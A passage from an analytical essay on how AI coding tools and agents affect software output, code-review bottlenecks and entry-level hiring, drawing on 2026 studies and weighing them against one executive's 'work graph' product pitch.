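Software is one of the fields where AI use is most advanced, so it is a good test of whether faster individuals make a firm more productive. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double their pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, which colleagues normally review before it goes into the product. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month.

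AI may not account for all of that. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same months, and arrived at a more cautious main estimate of a 46% gain. Two other methods put the average effect of adopting AI at only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though the researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

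The developers used commercial coding tools with no work graph, so general tools did not disappoint here. Murty could answer that a software company's code is already in files that an AI tool can read, so the tool gets much of its context without a work graph. The results partly fit that explanation. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase was not statistically significant. In older repositories, more of the reasoning behind the code may exist only in people's heads. However, the newer repositories also used more modern technology, which may also explain the difference.

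The extra code then needed review. Pull requests grew 3.1 times while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5 times. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is reassuring, but that measure can miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

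Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar bottleneck among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With the full set of tools, developers made 180% more commits (saved bundles of code changes) but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. The researchers also found more new apps on four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

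They explain the gap by treating AI output and human effort as poor substitutes for each other. Economists measure this with an elasticity of substitution, which Demirer and colleagues estimate at 0.25. To see what that implies, let C be the amount of code, R the human effort spent reviewing and releasing it, and Y the finished output, with C and R weighted equally and both starting at 1:

Y = (½C⁻³ + ½R⁻³)^(−1/3)

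If C doubles and R stays the same, Y rises by about 21%. Even if C grows without limit, Y rises by only 26%. The example uses equal weights, but there is a ceiling with any weights as long as people still have to do part of the work.

Neither study tests work graphs, and Demirer and colleagues do not cover software that companies write for internal use. Still, both give Murty a good argument for studying whole teams, because a map of the work might show that the delay is in review rather than writing. They also suggest a limit to what he can promise, because once review is the bottleneck, teaching an AI tool to write better first drafts will help mainly if the drafts need less review.

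### From throughput to headcount

If a company's workload changes by a factor of v and the same staff can now do g times as much in an hour, the hours it needs change by a factor of v / g. For the contracts team, g was about 1.3. The team therefore needs about 23% fewer hours if the number of contracts stays fixed, about the same hours if it grows by 30%, and about 15% more if it grows by 50%.

When a company sells what its team makes, v depends partly on price. If the company passes the whole saving on to customers and a 1% price cut raises sales by about ε%, the hours it needs change by a factor of 1.3^(ε − 1). That means 12% fewer hours if ε = 0.5 and 14% more if ε = 1.5. But a retailer uses its supplier contracts rather than selling them, and it probably needs about as many as it has suppliers and renewals. So once the team has cleared any backlog, faster drafting creates little new work.

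The software company, by contrast, clearly found uses for more than double the code. Its pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number while output per active developer rose to 2.09 times, which implies that about 50% more people were submitting code. Some of them may have been managers who had seldom written code before, so the increase isn't a count of new hires.

India's IT industry offers examples of the opposite. *AI and Jobs* (Mishra, Kedia and colleagues, 2026), a study supported by OpenAI, surveyed 651 respondents at Indian IT firms between November 2025 and January 2026. They named 1,928 divisions as the most affected by AI, and in 38% of these the team had shrunk while its output had grown. Mishra and colleagues see this as a sign that AI augments labor rather than displacing it. That may be true of the industry as a whole, where total employment kept growing, but displacement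 within a division would also produce a smaller team with higher output.

### Who does not get hired

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed employment evidence. It uses ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month and ranks occupations in five groups by how exposed their tasks are to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups (1 − 0.89 / 1.10). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

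The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers in exposed occupations did not leave or lose their jobs at a higher rate than before.

Augmentation and a shortage of entry-level jobs can coexist. Suppose a team of 20 loses two people a year and normally replaces them with graduates. If AI helps the remaining 18 do 11% more, they can cover the work of 20, and the company can skip that year's hiring. It has dismissed no one, and all 18 could honestly describe AI as a partner, but two graduates are still looking for work. A case study of the team would probably leave them out because they never joined it.

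How people use AI also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on conversations with its Claude models, sorted by whether the AI did a task for someone or helped them do it. Employment of the youngest workers fell most in occupations where AI did more of the tasks itself, but showed no such pattern where it mainly helped people. Among workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in occupations where more of the AI use was helping. These results support Murty's distinction between collaboration and substitution. They also make it important to judge an agent by what it does, since one that matches invoices and approves payments by itself is automating those tasks even if its maker calls it a colleague.

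All of this is correlation, and the size of the gap is uncertain. The gap between young workers in the most and least exposed groups shrinks from about 18 percentage points to 9 once the researchers account for how many people in each occupation have degrees. A national survey showed a gap of only about 2 points by 2024, too small to distinguish from zero. Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the AI explanation flawed. SIEPR suggests rising interest rates as another explanation, because two studies found that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after US rates rose in March 2022 but before ChatGPT's release. Yet accounting for exposure to interest rates barely changed Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimate, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. AI probably explains some of the gap, but no one has shown how much.

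France shows a similar pattern. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 8 October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Contract terminations also fell, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) links a 28% fall in junior office hiring to remote work, on the grounds that jobs people can do from home are easier to automate. Work done entirely on a screen is also the easiest for Soroco's software to record.

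In the Indian survey, 65% of respondents said their firms were hiring fewer people since adopting AI, and 24% said they were hiring more. About 55% reported fewer entry-level staff, while mid-level jobs were more likely to have grown than shrunk. When asked which roles AI was phasing out across the industry, respondents most often named data entry, clerical and back-office work, which is close to the work Soroco has spent years mapping. These results are at least broadly consistent with Murty's 2016 prediction about Indian technology hiring. His father's call for AI that creates jobs addresses the worry about job losses more directly than Murty's own public remarks do.

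Other evidence is more reassuring. According to SIEPR, US unemployment since 2022 has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 in the least exposed fifth. SIEPR also cites a study in which firms that bought AI systems increased employment by 10% over the next two years, but growing firms may be more likely to buy AI, so the increase could reflect growth that was already under way. *AI and Labor Markets* (Chandar, 2025) describes Danish research that found no difference in entry-level hiring between firms that adopted AI and those that didn't.

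People who keep their jobs may also find them changed. Armstrong and Shah found that workers were moving from doing tasks to supervising them. Supervision can be skilled and well paid, as it is for operators of nuclear plants, or it can mean checking machine-written text all day. Murty's word "partner" could describe either kind of work.

### The sweeping forecasts

None of these figures comes close to the most dramatic predictions. SIEPR cites a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs and that unemployment could reach 20%. According to Mishra and colleagues, he was referring to half of *entry-level* white-collar jobs, over one to five years. That would be far fewer jobs, and it fits better with where the decline has appeared so far. The investor Vinod Khosla made a stronger prediction about India, warning that "all IT services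 will be replaced in the next five years." That would upend both Cognizant and Infosys.

Some AI leaders are skeptical of the job losses companies already attribute to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks technology companies are "AI-washing" their layoffs, or blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway, according to an article SIEPR cites. Murty does not appear to have responded publicly to any of these forecasts. Payroll data up to June 2026 can't refute the forecasts, because most of the period the forecasts cover hasn't happened yet.

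### Could the work graph replace the team?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may substitute for codified knowledge, such as textbooks and written procedures, while complementing tacit knowledge that people gain through practice. In their data, employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge. If tacit knowledge protects experienced staff, Murty's work graph could weaken that protection, because it is designed to record how they work. At the retailer, for example, the habit of checking a supplier's credit rating became something the model could learn.

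Murty could reply that the record was incomplete, because someone still had to explain what a poor rating meant for a contract. New suppliers and regulations will keep raising such questions, and a company that dismissed the whole team would have no one to answer them. That is a good reason to keep some experts but a weaker reason to keep all of them, because one person's explanation can improve every draft the AI writes afterwards. It also leaves open where the next experts will come from if companies stop hiring beginners.

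AI might help with that. In a call-center study that SIEPR describes, an AI assistant helped agents resolve 15% more issues per hour overall, and helped novices and less-skilled workers resolve 30% more. A company could use a work graph to train graduates faster and hire more of them. The US and French figures show little sign that employers in exposed occupations are doing so.

### Could agents find the context themselves?

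More capable agents may need less help from Murty's software. The coding tools that Demirer and colleagues studied have quickly become more independent. The first only suggested code as a programmer typed, and they raised the number of commits by about 40%. The newest can work through a task without supervision, and adding them to the earlier tools brought the gain to 180%. An agent that can work alone might also search a company's files, read old emails and ask a colleague when it gets stuck. Cognizant's sales system already draws on emails, contracts and documents, most of which an agent could read without anyone recording clicks.

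Murty could reply that coding agents have an unusual advantage, because much of what they need is already in files. Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not carry over to other fields. In a contracts department, some habits aren't recorded in any file, so an agent can't search for them. A work graph could still capture some of these habits. But even if Murty is right that agents need context, the more they can learn by reading and asking, the less a company needs to pay someone else to provide it.
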